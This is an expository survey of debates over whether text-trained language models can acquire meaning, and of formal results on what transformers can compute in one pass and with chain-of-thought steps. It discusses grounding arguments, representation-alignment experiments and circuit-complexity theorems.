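The argument doesn't depend on layers or attention. It applies to any system that learns only by predicting strings, however many strings it sees.

### The octopus, the room and the dictionary

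Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It gets away with replying "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to send in reply to similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would give itself away here.

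Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail to give useful advice, but the behaviour of later language models counts against this. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observed that language models often gave plausible answers to questions of this kind. They retell the story so that the humans may never notice the switch, and ask whether the messages would mean anything even then. The octopus also can't pick out a coconut from a row of physical objects, and good advice by telegraph wouldn't show that it could.

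Bender and Koller add two stricter tests. In one, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but not on any program's inputs or outputs, must run a program. In the other, a model trained on English text and a separate collection of unlabelled photographs is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that the tests are unfair, but say that this is the point, because the training data lack what the tests require.

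The story has two predecessors. One is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a library of books. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle holds that nothing in it does. The usual reply is that the person is only one component, like a computer's processor, so the person's ignorance doesn't settle whether the whole system understands. Searle grants that rules for manipulating symbols could produce perfect answers, but Bender and Koller doubt that a system built from form alone could.

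In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. He used this example to illustrate the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols inside a machine could have a meaning of their own, without a person to interpret them. Harnad raised the problem for programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, and thought neural networks could help by connecting the symbols to perception.

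### Meaning as conceptual role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the idea that what a word refers to determines its meaning. "Justice" has no object to point at and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, yet both mean something. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in meaning. A postage stamp could be made of glass or, among intelligent ants, of pheromones. Something is a stamp roughly because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore lies mainly in its relations to concepts like payment and delivery, which philosophers call its conceptual role.

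They argue that text carries information about these roles because people's concepts produced it, just as the moon's motion carries information about gravity. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but it may know that coconuts grow on palms and have hard shells. Similarly, the word "water" meant something to people before they knew that water was H₂O.

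If they are right, a researcher can determine what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture, training data or objective.

Millière and Buckner point out that the theory traditionally requires sensitivity to inference, not only similar vectors for similar words. A model that stores "bachelor" near "unmarried" has captured an association, but it must also infer that Sam is unmarried if he is a bachelor, without inferring that every unmarried person is a bachelor.

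*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the reply altogether and denies meaning even to a model's "and". The theory suits words like "and" best, because they refer to nothing and a few rules of logic fix their role. But if a model could follow those rules perfectly and still mean nothing by "and", the objection can't rest on a lack of contact with objects such as coconuts. It needs some other requirement, such as an intention to communicate.

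### Reference without contact

Coelho Mollo and Millière still require that words connect to the world, but they distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Referential grounding links a word to the thing it stands for. Sensorimotor grounding links it to a perception or movement, and relational grounding links it to other words. Communicative grounding is how two speakers make sure they understand each other. Epistemic grounding is a link to stored facts, such as those in a database.

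Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Harnad's proposal relied on sensorimotor grounding, which connects one internal representation to another. A camera image reaches a network as numbers, just as text does, and something still has to make those numbers represent a coconut. They think the right causal history does this, and that models post-trained on human feedback are the best candidates for having it. If raters mark down wrong answers about the capital of Australia, for example, a fact about Australia has helped to shape the weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that such a model understands anything.

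People often refer to things they have never encountered. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the mathematician Peano, whom speakers can talk about because others used the name before them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference in this way from the people who wrote their training text. This fits Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke's view that reference doesn't require direct perception, which Millière and Buckner call the prevailing view in the philosophy of language.

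A critic can reply that a newcomer who says "Peano" intends to refer to whoever the others mean, whereas a parrot that repeats the sound refers to nobody. Whether a model is more like the newcomer or the parrot depends on whether it has anything like that intention. The survey also reports a 2022 poll in which researchers in natural language processing were split roughly evenly on whether training on text alone could give a model any non-trivial understanding of language.

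### What theorems show about form

The Java test has a loophole, which Bender and Koller acknowledge. Real code includes unit tests, lines such as "assert x == 3" that programmers expect to be true, and these give clues about what the code does. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how far such clues could take a perfect learner. They let it ask whether any two expressions $e$ and $e'$ have the same value in a context $\kappa$:

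$$\aleph_L(e,e'\mid\kappa)=1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad[\![e\mid\kappa]\!]_L=[\![e'\mid\kappa]\!]_L.$$

The double brackets stand for the value of an expression in the language $L$. The learner succeeds if it can represent every expression so that a second program, without access to the answers, can tell from the representations which expressions have the same value.

They prove that this is possible if an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid, as in simple arithmetic. To represent "2+6", the learner checks all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to "2+6", and stores that string's position. The search ends when it reaches "2+6" itself, if not earlier. "4+4" gets the same position because it has the same first match. This procedure groups expressions that have the same value, but it doesn't connect them to eight of anything. The positive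 result therefore concerns relations between expressions, as conceptual role does, and not reference.

If an expression's value can depend on context, as with variables and pronouns, learning meaning from text alone can become impossible. Merrill and colleagues give the example of Python programs that compare a number with a hidden constant, which may be infinite. However many numbers the learner asks about, a finite constant larger than all of them would give the same answers as an infinite one. This rules out learning every language in an infinite class exactly, but not approximating meaning well for the programs people write. The researchers make no strong claims about natural language, although they expect it to be harder.

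Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, study what speakers intend on particular occasions. If $M$ is the intended meaning, $U$ the utterance and $C$ the context, the uncertainty that remains after hearing the words is

$$H(M\mid U)=H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who knows the context. The second is the part that only context can resolve. For a finite set $\mathcal M$ of possible meanings, they prove that the probability $p$ of recovering the right one from any representation of the words satisfies

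$$p\leq 1-\frac{H(M\mid U)-H_2(p)}{\log(|\mathcal M|-1)},$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. Suppose "It's cold in here" is equally likely to be a request to close the window, a request to turn up the heating, a request for a jacket or a mere remark. The words then leave two bits of uncertainty, and the formula limits any listener to 25%.

More training text cannot raise that limit, but the same limit applies to a person who reads only the sentence. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as context, and a chatbot can read that. Their theorem shows that words often carry too little information to identify what a speaker meant, but it does not show that the words mean nothing to the system.

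### Colour, space and the shape of images

Early experiments tested whether text-trained models had learned how things in the world are related, using subjects with a known structure, such as colour. Orange, for example, lies between red and yellow. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, which found that a text-trained model had recovered key parts of this colour geometry. They also cite Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave language models a few examples linking words to colour codes or to directions in a grid made of text. The largest model could then often apply related words that weren't in the examples. This suggests that it had already learned how the words relate to each other and needed only a few examples to link them to the colours or directions.

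Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Meta's Llama 2 models. The probes could estimate a place's location, or when a historical figure lived, from the model's activations for the name. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) lists this among the findings that have led some researchers to think text can ground meaning.

Relations between colours don't include what the colours look like. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares text-trained models with people born blind, whose knowledge of how animals look matches sighted people's on most dimensions but differs on colour.

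Newer work compares text models with image models directly. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models converge on the same representation of the world whatever kind of data they learn from. To measure how similar two models' representations are, they use a collection of captioned images. For each image, they find its $k$ nearest neighbours in the image model and its caption's $k$ nearest neighbours in the text model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common.

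In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured a score of 0.135 for an image model and a text model on 1,024 image-caption pairs with $k=10$. Chance would give about 0.01. With 15 million image-caption pairs, the score fell to 0.008, while scores between models trained on the same kind of data were far more stable. In a large collection, the image model's nearest neighbour to a photograph of a car may be another car in the same pose, while the text model's may be a caption about the same make. When $k$ grew in proportion to the collection, the score held steady. The models therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions raised the score, but the gains levelled off after 100 to 250 words.

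Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) again used small collections, but with more informative captions, in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* Alignment scores rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Language models that did better on a test of general knowledge also aligned better with vision (a correlation of 0.66).

Part of the remaining gap may come from next-token training. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) point out that this training relates the beginning of a document to its continuation, which share an author's wording as well as a subject. They instead trained a 109-million-parameter text model to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same scene. It scored 0.184 on Huh and colleagues' test, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model 660 times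 larger, scored 0.154. Text evidently contains more visual structure than next-token prediction extracts. But their training also used information about which descriptions belonged to the same scene, which ordinary text seldom provides.

### Matching words to pictures without captions

Bender and Koller designed their photograph test so that nothing would connect the words with the pictures. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, recovered much of the connection between images and texts without being given any matched pairs. Their method sorts the images into 30 clusters and the texts into another 30, and looks for the pairing of clusters that best matches the similarities among image clusters to those among text clusters. It then alternates between matching individual images with texts and rotating one set of vectors to fit the other.

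They measured the error rate as the share of texts that ended up closer to an image than its true caption did. It averaged 0.154 across 21 combinations of models, where chance would give 0.5. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, scores 0.0006. When the images and texts came from different datasets, the error rose only to 0.236. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) then combined several image models and several text models before matching, which cut the average error from 0.1457 to 0.0099. Matching each pair of models separately failed in 68 of 105 cases, while the combined method failed in none.

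These methods don't count jumping dogs, and most of their texts are captions written to describe pictures. Schnaus and colleagues note that much web text describes nothing visible. Still, the results contradict Bender and Koller's claim that the form of English sentences contains no information about what they refer to. Given a crate of unlabelled photographs, their octopus could probably work out roughly which ones show coconuts.

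Without the photographs, the octopus has only the structure, which may fit more than one thing. Suppose all it knows about the compass is that north is opposite south, east is opposite west, and north and south each lie next to both east and west. These facts stay true if the compass is given a quarter turn, so the octopus can't tell which direction is north. Learning that the sun rises in the east helps only if something already connects the word "sun" to the sun.

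Balestriero and LeCun prove a corresponding mathematical result for idealised models with standardised $k$-dimensional vectors. Rotating the vectors leaves their averages and correlations unchanged, so these statistics aren't enough to align text with images, but $k$ suitable matched pairs are. The matching experiments show that finer irregularities in the shape formed by the vectors are sometimes enough without any pairs.

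Even a unique fit could be an accident. If the wind blew sand into the shape of the streets of Paris, the pattern would match Paris but would not be a map of it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) therefore requires that the patterns among words match patterns among things and also have the right causal history. Text-trained models plausibly meet some version of this condition, since real coconuts affected the people who wrote about them, and that writing shaped the models' weights. Matching structure and this history may together be enough for reference, but better measurements of alignment won't settle whether such an indirect history counts.

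### Images, tools and the remaining objection

The leading models no longer learn from form alone. They are also trained on human feedback, which Cheng and Cotterell count as a signal about successful communication that raw text lacks, and many train on captioned images. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning to the extent that such additions represent what speakers intend, so their impossibility argument doesn't cover these models. Tools also remove the obstacle in the Java test, because a model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result gets the inputs and outputs that were missing from the code on GitHub.

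Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think that these additions don't solve the basic problem. They list seven differences between human and machine judgement, in grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value. On grounding, they argue that people start from perception and social life, while language models start from text and learn how language is used rather than what is true. They think images don't change this, because the model receives them as ready-made vectors and doesn't explore the world with a body. In their view, search tools and databases make the model's answers more convincing but don't make it know more.

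Some of their evidence concerns missing information. They say a model given a transcript may miss sarcasm that a listener would hear in the speaker's voice, but a person who has only the transcript can't hear the voice either. They also claim more broadly that models work with statistical regularities and not with representations of the world, but a model can do both. The small transformers that tracked hidden causes learned from statistics and used their representations of those causes. The agreement between text and image models is also hard to explain if text-trained models capture only patterns in language.

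Their point about exploration is stronger. A child who drops a cup finds out what dropping it does. A model trained only on a fixed set of text and pictures gets no such feedback, because nothing in the set changes in response to what the model does. Software agents get some feedback, because when a program crashes, the error depends on what the computer did and not on what people usually write next. That gives a model contact with computers and files, but not with physical objects such as coconuts.

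## What one pass through a fixed number of layers can compute

Having a fixed number of layers is more specific to the transformer than learning from text or predicting the next token, which many other systems also do. It has also led to the most rigorous arguments about what the design rules out.

In a single pass, each layer processes all positions at once, and the next layer starts from the results. A step that needs the result of another step has to happen later in the stack. A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. This limit is the same for a prompt of ten tokens as for one of ten thousand, because the extra tokens add only work done in parallel.

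Recurrent networks, the usual choice for language before transformers, read one token at a time and update a running state, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. They are slow to train because each step needs the result of the one before. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) argue that the parallel processing that lets developers train transformers on enormous amounts of text also keeps each pass shallow. They suspect that any design that is equally parallel has similar limits.

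### Circuits of constant depth

Theorists measure this limit with Boolean circuits. A circuit takes in bits and passes them through gates, each of which outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each length $n$.

AC0 is the class of problems that such families can solve with constant depth, only AND, OR and NOT gates, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. In both classes, one simple program must be able to generate the whole family. Otherwise a family could have a separate answer hard-coded for each length and solve problems that no algorithm can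 solve.

Parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s, shows the difference. Complexity theorists proved in the 1980s that it lies outside AC0. With majority gates, one can build gates that test whether at least $k$ inputs are 1, which makes parity easy to compute. A five-bit string has exactly three 1s if it has at least three but not at least four, and it has an odd number of 1s if it has exactly one, three or five. Longer strings need more of these tests, but the tests run in parallel, so the depth stays the same.

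TC0 contains a good deal of arithmetic, including multiplying and dividing long numbers and adding up $n$ of them (Chiang, 2024, *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*).

### The theorem and its proof

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the number of layers is fixed and that the information at each position fits in $c\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is a constant. Twenty bits are enough to number a million positions but far too few to store a million-token text. Under these assumptions, every yes-or-no problem that a softmax transformer solves at all lengths in one pass is in TC0.

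The proof replaces each layer with a circuit. A function of $c\log n$ bits has only $2^{c\log n}=n^c$ possible inputs (with logarithms to base 2), so a circuit can contain the whole table of answers. It needs one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each bit of the output, which gives a depth of 3. Such tables can replace the feed-forward network and the calculation of attention scores. Attention also has to add up $n$ numbers to form its weighted average, and circuits with majority gates can do that in constant depth. If the addition takes depth $a$, a transformer with $L$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

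$$3+(9+2a)L.$$

For 100 layers this is $903+200a$, whatever the length of the prompt.

More exact arithmetic doesn't help, since Chiang proved that the result still holds if the number of bits grows as any fixed power of $n$. Real models are more restricted because they use numbers of fixed size, often 16 bits. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a model with fixed precision can't spread its attention evenly over longer and longer texts, and can compute only functions in AC0.

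Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer that can evaluate any TC0 circuit described in its prompt, so one set of weights can carry out many different calculations if the prompt supplies the right instructions.

### Parity: possible but hard to learn

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved the first limits of this kind. One proof covers models with hard attention, where each head attends only to the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that fixing a small share of the input symbols can draw the heads' attention to those symbols, so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining ones. Parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, depends on every bit, so such a model must fail to compute it on long strings. The same method shows that the model can't check whether brackets match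 in long strings either.

Hahn proved that, with softmax attention, changing one earlier token changes the final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the input length. For example, if a head averages evenly over 1,000 bits, flipping one bit moves the average by only 0.001. As the input gets longer, the model's predictions after an even and an odd number of 1s therefore become harder to tell apart.

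Hahn's proof left out layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each vector and can magnify tiny differences. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak used layer normalization to construct a transformer that computes parity, but they could not train a model to learn this solution, according to Hahn and Rofin's *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024).

Hahn and Rofin explain why transformers struggle to learn parity. They define a function's average sensitivity as the average number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For an input of $n$ bits, this is $n$ for parity, grows only as $\sqrt n$ for majority, and is 1 for "What is the first bit?" They proved that if a transformer computes a function as sensitive as parity, even a tiny random change to its weights will greatly change its output on sufficiently long inputs. Weights that work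 are therefore isolated, so training is unlikely to find them. Recurrent networks learn parity easily. A transformer's failure at parity is thus evidence that training didn't find working weights, rather than that the design doesn't allow them.

### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and the task is to read a long list of swaps and work out where each cup ends up. With only two cups, the answer would depend only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which is the parity problem again. With five, the order of the swaps also matters. Swapping the cups in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, gives BCADE, but making the same two swaps in reverse order gives CABDE.

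Mathematicians call this the word problem for S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that it is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows in proportion to $\log n$. NC1 contains TC0, and most theorists believe NC1 is larger. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the cups through every possible series of swaps in one pass.

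Chiang gives an example closer to logic. A transformer can check that the brackets in a formula such as $(0\wedge\neg1)\vee(\neg0\wedge1)$ match, however long the formula is. (This goes beyond the models that Hahn studied.) But working out whether the formula is true is as hard as tracking the cups.

The depth required grows very slowly with the number of swaps, though. To track 1,000 swaps, one can combine neighbouring pairs into 500 rearrangements, then combine those in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds, and a million swaps take only 20. If a transformer could complete each round in two layers, it could track a million swaps with 40 layers.

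### Composing two facts in one layer

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved a limit that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. Their example is a prompt that lists people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen"), then people's professions ("Helen is a doctor"), and asks for the profession of John's mother. If $g$ maps a person to their mother and $f$ maps a person to their profession, the answer is $f(g(\text{John}))$.

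Suppose each function has $n$ possible inputs and $n$ possible outputs, and a single attention layer has $H$ heads that each output $d$ numbers of $p$ bits. Peng and colleagues proved that the layer can't answer every such question correctly if

$$H(d+1)p<n\log_2 n.$$

The proof involves three people. Faye knows $f$, Grace knows $g$, and Xavier knows $x$ and has to give the answer. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace only has to send "Helen". Faye doesn't know that Helen is the person who matters, so her message has to cover everyone's profession. There are $n^n$ possible functions $f$, so it takes $n\log_2 n$ bits to distinguish them. If Faye sends fewer, two different functions must produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which is right for someone to whom they assign different professions.

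In a single attention layer, the position of "John" has the same limitation as Xavier, because it collects information from the list of professions before it has received "Helen" from the list of mothers. In each head, the professions contribute $d$ numbers to the weighted sum of values and one number to the sum of the weights. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, that is $H(d+1)p$ bits in total.

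The original base transformer has 8 heads with 64 numbers each. With 32-bit numbers, that comes to $8\times65\times32=16{,}640$ bits, so the theorem applies to lists of about 1,600 people or more. Peng and colleagues also proved that if $f$ and $g$ are random, the error rate is at least

$$\frac{n\log_2 n-H(d+1)p}{3n\log_2 n}.$$

For 10,000 people this is about 29%.

A second layer removes the obstacle, because the first can bring "Helen" to the position of "John" and the second can then look up Helen's profession. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the argument to deeper models. They defined a task that chains $L$ functions together and proved that an $L$-layer decoder can't solve it if

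$$Hdp\leq n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is now the length of the prompt. A decoder with one more layer can solve it and stay small.

This result is important in theory because it holds for any fixed number of layers and doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture, but the prompts it covers are far too long to occur in practice. With the same 8 heads, each with 64 numbers of 32 bits, $Hdp$ is $2^{14}$. For a model with only two layers, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least $(2^{14})^{256}=2^{3584}$ tokens, which is more than $10^{1000}$. Such a model may well fail on much shorter prompts, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

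### What the theorems leave open

The TC0 theorem concerns a fixed model that must handle inputs of every length. Hahn pointed out that for any maximum length, someone could build a transformer that handles parity or brackets perfectly up to that length, though it might need more layers, more heads or larger weights. Real models have a maximum input length, and the theorem doesn't establish how large or deep a model must be to handle inputs up to that length. The theorem also concerns only perfect solutions, so a model that tracks the cups correctly in 99.9% of cases doesn't count as solving the problem.

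The limit on tracking cups also depends on TC0 being different from NC1, which nobody has proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody even knows whether TC0 contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Both questions are separate from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about how long an ordinary algorithm needs to solve the logic problem 3-SAT. Resolving that hypothesis would not settle whether TC0 equals NC1.

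Some problems thought to lie outside TC0 look like reasoning. Peng and colleagues discuss derivability, which asks whether a series of permitted steps leads from given starting points to a given conclusion. If a standard conjecture about computer memory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem in one pass at every length. Peng and colleagues think that results like this largely explain why transformers had done badly in experiments on logic puzzles and on multiplying long numbers. But such results can't explain the failures at multiplication. Evaluating an arbitrary arithmetic circuit may lie outside TC0, but multiplication is a special case that lies inside it.

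### Shortcuts through a long process

A process that people describe as a long series of steps may not require one. Flipping a switch once for every 1 in a string gives its parity, but so does counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, takes up the idea of Liu and colleagues that transformers learn "shortcut automata". An automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. The switch has two states and the row of cups has 120. A shortcut gives the same answers as the automaton without going through its states one at a time.

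A third shortcut, besides counting and combining swaps in pairs, works only on inputs of limited length. Suppose a model trained on strings of up to 40 bits has stored which totals from 0 to 40 are odd. It would get every string of up to 40 bits right but have no basis for answering when a string has 41 ones. Hahn and Rofin cite several experiments in which transformers that had learned parity on short strings failed on longer ones.

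Whether a shortcut counts as reasoning in the stronger sense depends on whether the model uses intermediate results to reach its answer. A model that combines swaps in pairs does, although it groups the steps differently from a person who follows the cups one swap at a time. A model that only looks up stored answers has no intermediate results to use. Both models could score 100% on a test with short strings, so a researcher would have to try longer strings or change the models' activations to tell them apart.

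### Padding, looping and greater depth

Changing the design can change this limit. The simplest change is padding, which adds filler tokens such as dots to the prompt. These tokens carry no information, but they give the model more positions to compute with. Attention compares pairs of positions, so $n$ tokens allow only about $n^2$ comparisons per head in each layer, and some circuits need more than that. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) gives a construction in which the extra positions act as a circuit's gates. Attention averages the inputs to each gate, and the average shows whether they reach the gate's threshold.

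Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that, with enough padding and precision that grows as $\log n$, transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem in TC0 and no others. With constant precision, the class is AC0 instead.

Looping does take them beyond it. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, so it gains depth without extra weights. Svete and colleagues showed that if the number of loops grows as $\log n$, padded transformers can solve everything that threshold circuits of that depth can, including tracking the cups. This growth is slow, because doubling the input length adds only one to its base-2 logarithm. Adding layers would also provide the extra depth, but longer inputs would then require building a deeper model.

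Even if the number of loops grows as a higher power of $\log n$, a looped transformer can still solve only problems that a parallel computer could solve quickly. Most theorists think this excludes some problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) describe a construction in which a model that runs its block $L$ times per token can simulate a general-purpose computer with $L$ times fewer tokens than it would need without loops. The construction requires a cache already filled with suitable values, and they don't count the work of filling it. They also conjecture that such models might be hard to train, because next-token prediction gives no direct feedback on the hidden steps. If such models became common, the length of a written chain of thought would no longer show how many sequential steps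 the model had taken.

### From "one pass cannot" to "cannot reason"

To conclude from these theorems that a language model can't reason, a critic needs two more premises. One is that a system can reason only if it can solve problems like the cups at every length. People don't meet that standard in a fixed time either. Nobody could follow a thousand swaps in one second, but that doesn't show that people can't reason. Many useful inferences also need only a few steps. Getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin takes two, and a model with dozens of layers has room for them.

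But the comparison with people also supports the critic. A person can spend longer on a longer problem, while a single pass takes the same number of steps however hard the question is. If a model is asked about a very long series of swaps and answers with a single token, it can't have followed the swaps one by one, so it must have used a shortcut, remembered something similar or guessed.

The critic also assumes that the model makes only one pass, which is false of a model that writes out its working. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their theorem doesn't cover a decoder that reads its own earlier output. With enough written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve problems that theorists think are well outside TC0.

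Klein draws the more modest conclusion that the architecture keeps transformers from processing language as people do. Klein argues that human language processing relies on branching structures such as trees, while the residual stream seems to support at most an ordered list. Klein admits that this is "not an entirely knockdown argument", because later positions could store information about a whole tree. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the proof that transformers can check nested brackets, since nesting is a tree structure. Even if Klein is right, a system that reaches its conclusions differently from us may still be reasoning, and Klein does not present the difference as a defect.

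## Reasoning by writing out intermediate steps

Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers, and the new pass can use whatever the earlier tokens recorded. To follow five cups through 1,000 swaps, a model can write down the order of the cups after each swap and use it to work out the next order. Each update is a small calculation, and the number of passes grows with the number of swaps, so the model doesn't need to fit all 1,000 steps into a single pass.

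Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person forgets everything that has happened in the room. In each interval there is time to read the board and add one word. The person can still solve a long problem by writing intermediate results on the board. If $S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps and $\mathcal M$ is one run of the model, the process is

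$$S_{k+1}=S_k\oplus\mathcal M(S_k),$$

where $\oplus$ adds the new token to the end. The key-value cache doesn't change this picture, because it only saves work.

### How much a given number of steps adds

Theorists treat written steps as a resource, like a computer's running time, and ask how many a model needs for a prompt of $n$ tokens.

Writing out about $\log n$ intermediate steps, where $n$ is the length of the prompt, adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a model with so few steps can solve only problems that need very little working memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta give a tighter limit, TC0, which is also the limit for a single pass. This is because there are so few short chains that a circuit of reasonable size can check all of them in parallel to find the one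 the model would write. For example, a prompt of a million tokens gives about 20 steps, and with a vocabulary of two tokens, 20 steps allow only $2^{20}$ chains, or about a million.

With about $n$ steps, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, including the row of cups. More generally, let $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ be the class of problems that some transformer can solve with about $t(n)$ written steps, and $\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))$ the class that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about that many steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

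$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2),$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. The right-hand side holds because an ordinary computer can run the transformer. At each step it has to compare the new token with all earlier ones, which is where the squares come from. If $t(n)$ is a fixed power of $n$, both sides are polynomial, so transformers with polynomially many steps solve exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time.

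This result applies to average-hard attention, in which a head divides its attention equally among the positions tied for the highest score and ignores the rest. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a related result for models that store each number in a fixed number of bits. With $T$ steps, such a model can solve any problem a circuit with $T$ gates can.

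*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that there is no point beyond which extra steps stop helping. Some problems can be solved with about $n^{2.01}$ steps but not with $n^2$, and the same holds for other powers from $n$ upwards. Unlike the claim that a single pass can't track the cups, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

### Simulating a Turing machine

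A transformer that can write out an unlimited number of intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that sits on one cell, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head. The rule for that symbol and the machine's current state determines what it writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next.

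In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. The token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Nothing in the text shows the whole tape, so the transformer has to reconstruct the symbol that is now under the head. Suppose the head started at cell 0 and the chain records three steps: write X and move right, write Y and move right, write Z and move left. The transformer then does the following:

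1. It adds up the moves to find the head. Since $1+1-1=1$, the head is at cell 1.
2. It finds the last step that the machine took at cell 1, which was the second.
3. It reads the symbol written at that step, which is Y.

If the head has never visited a cell, the symbol comes from the input or is blank. The feed-forward network then applies the rule, and the model writes the next token.

Adding the moves is difficult because attention averages them instead. The head is at cell 1 after one step and again after three, but the average move is $1$ the first time and $1/3$ the second. To identify both averages with the same cell, the model pairs each one with 1 divided by the number of steps. This gives $(1,1)$ and $(1/3,1/3)$, which point in the same direction, and layer normalization rescales them to the same length. Attention can then match them, with an extra term that favours the most recent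 match.

The construction uses average-hard attention, heads that can't attend to their own position and a more flexible form of layer normalization, none of which is standard. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for softmax attention. Because softmax attention is well suited to counting, the proof simulates a counter machine, which stores whole numbers, adds to or subtracts from them and tests whether they are zero. To handle arbitrary inputs, it also needs positional encodings that depend on how two positions relate to each other. Without these, the method can't even recognise palindromes.

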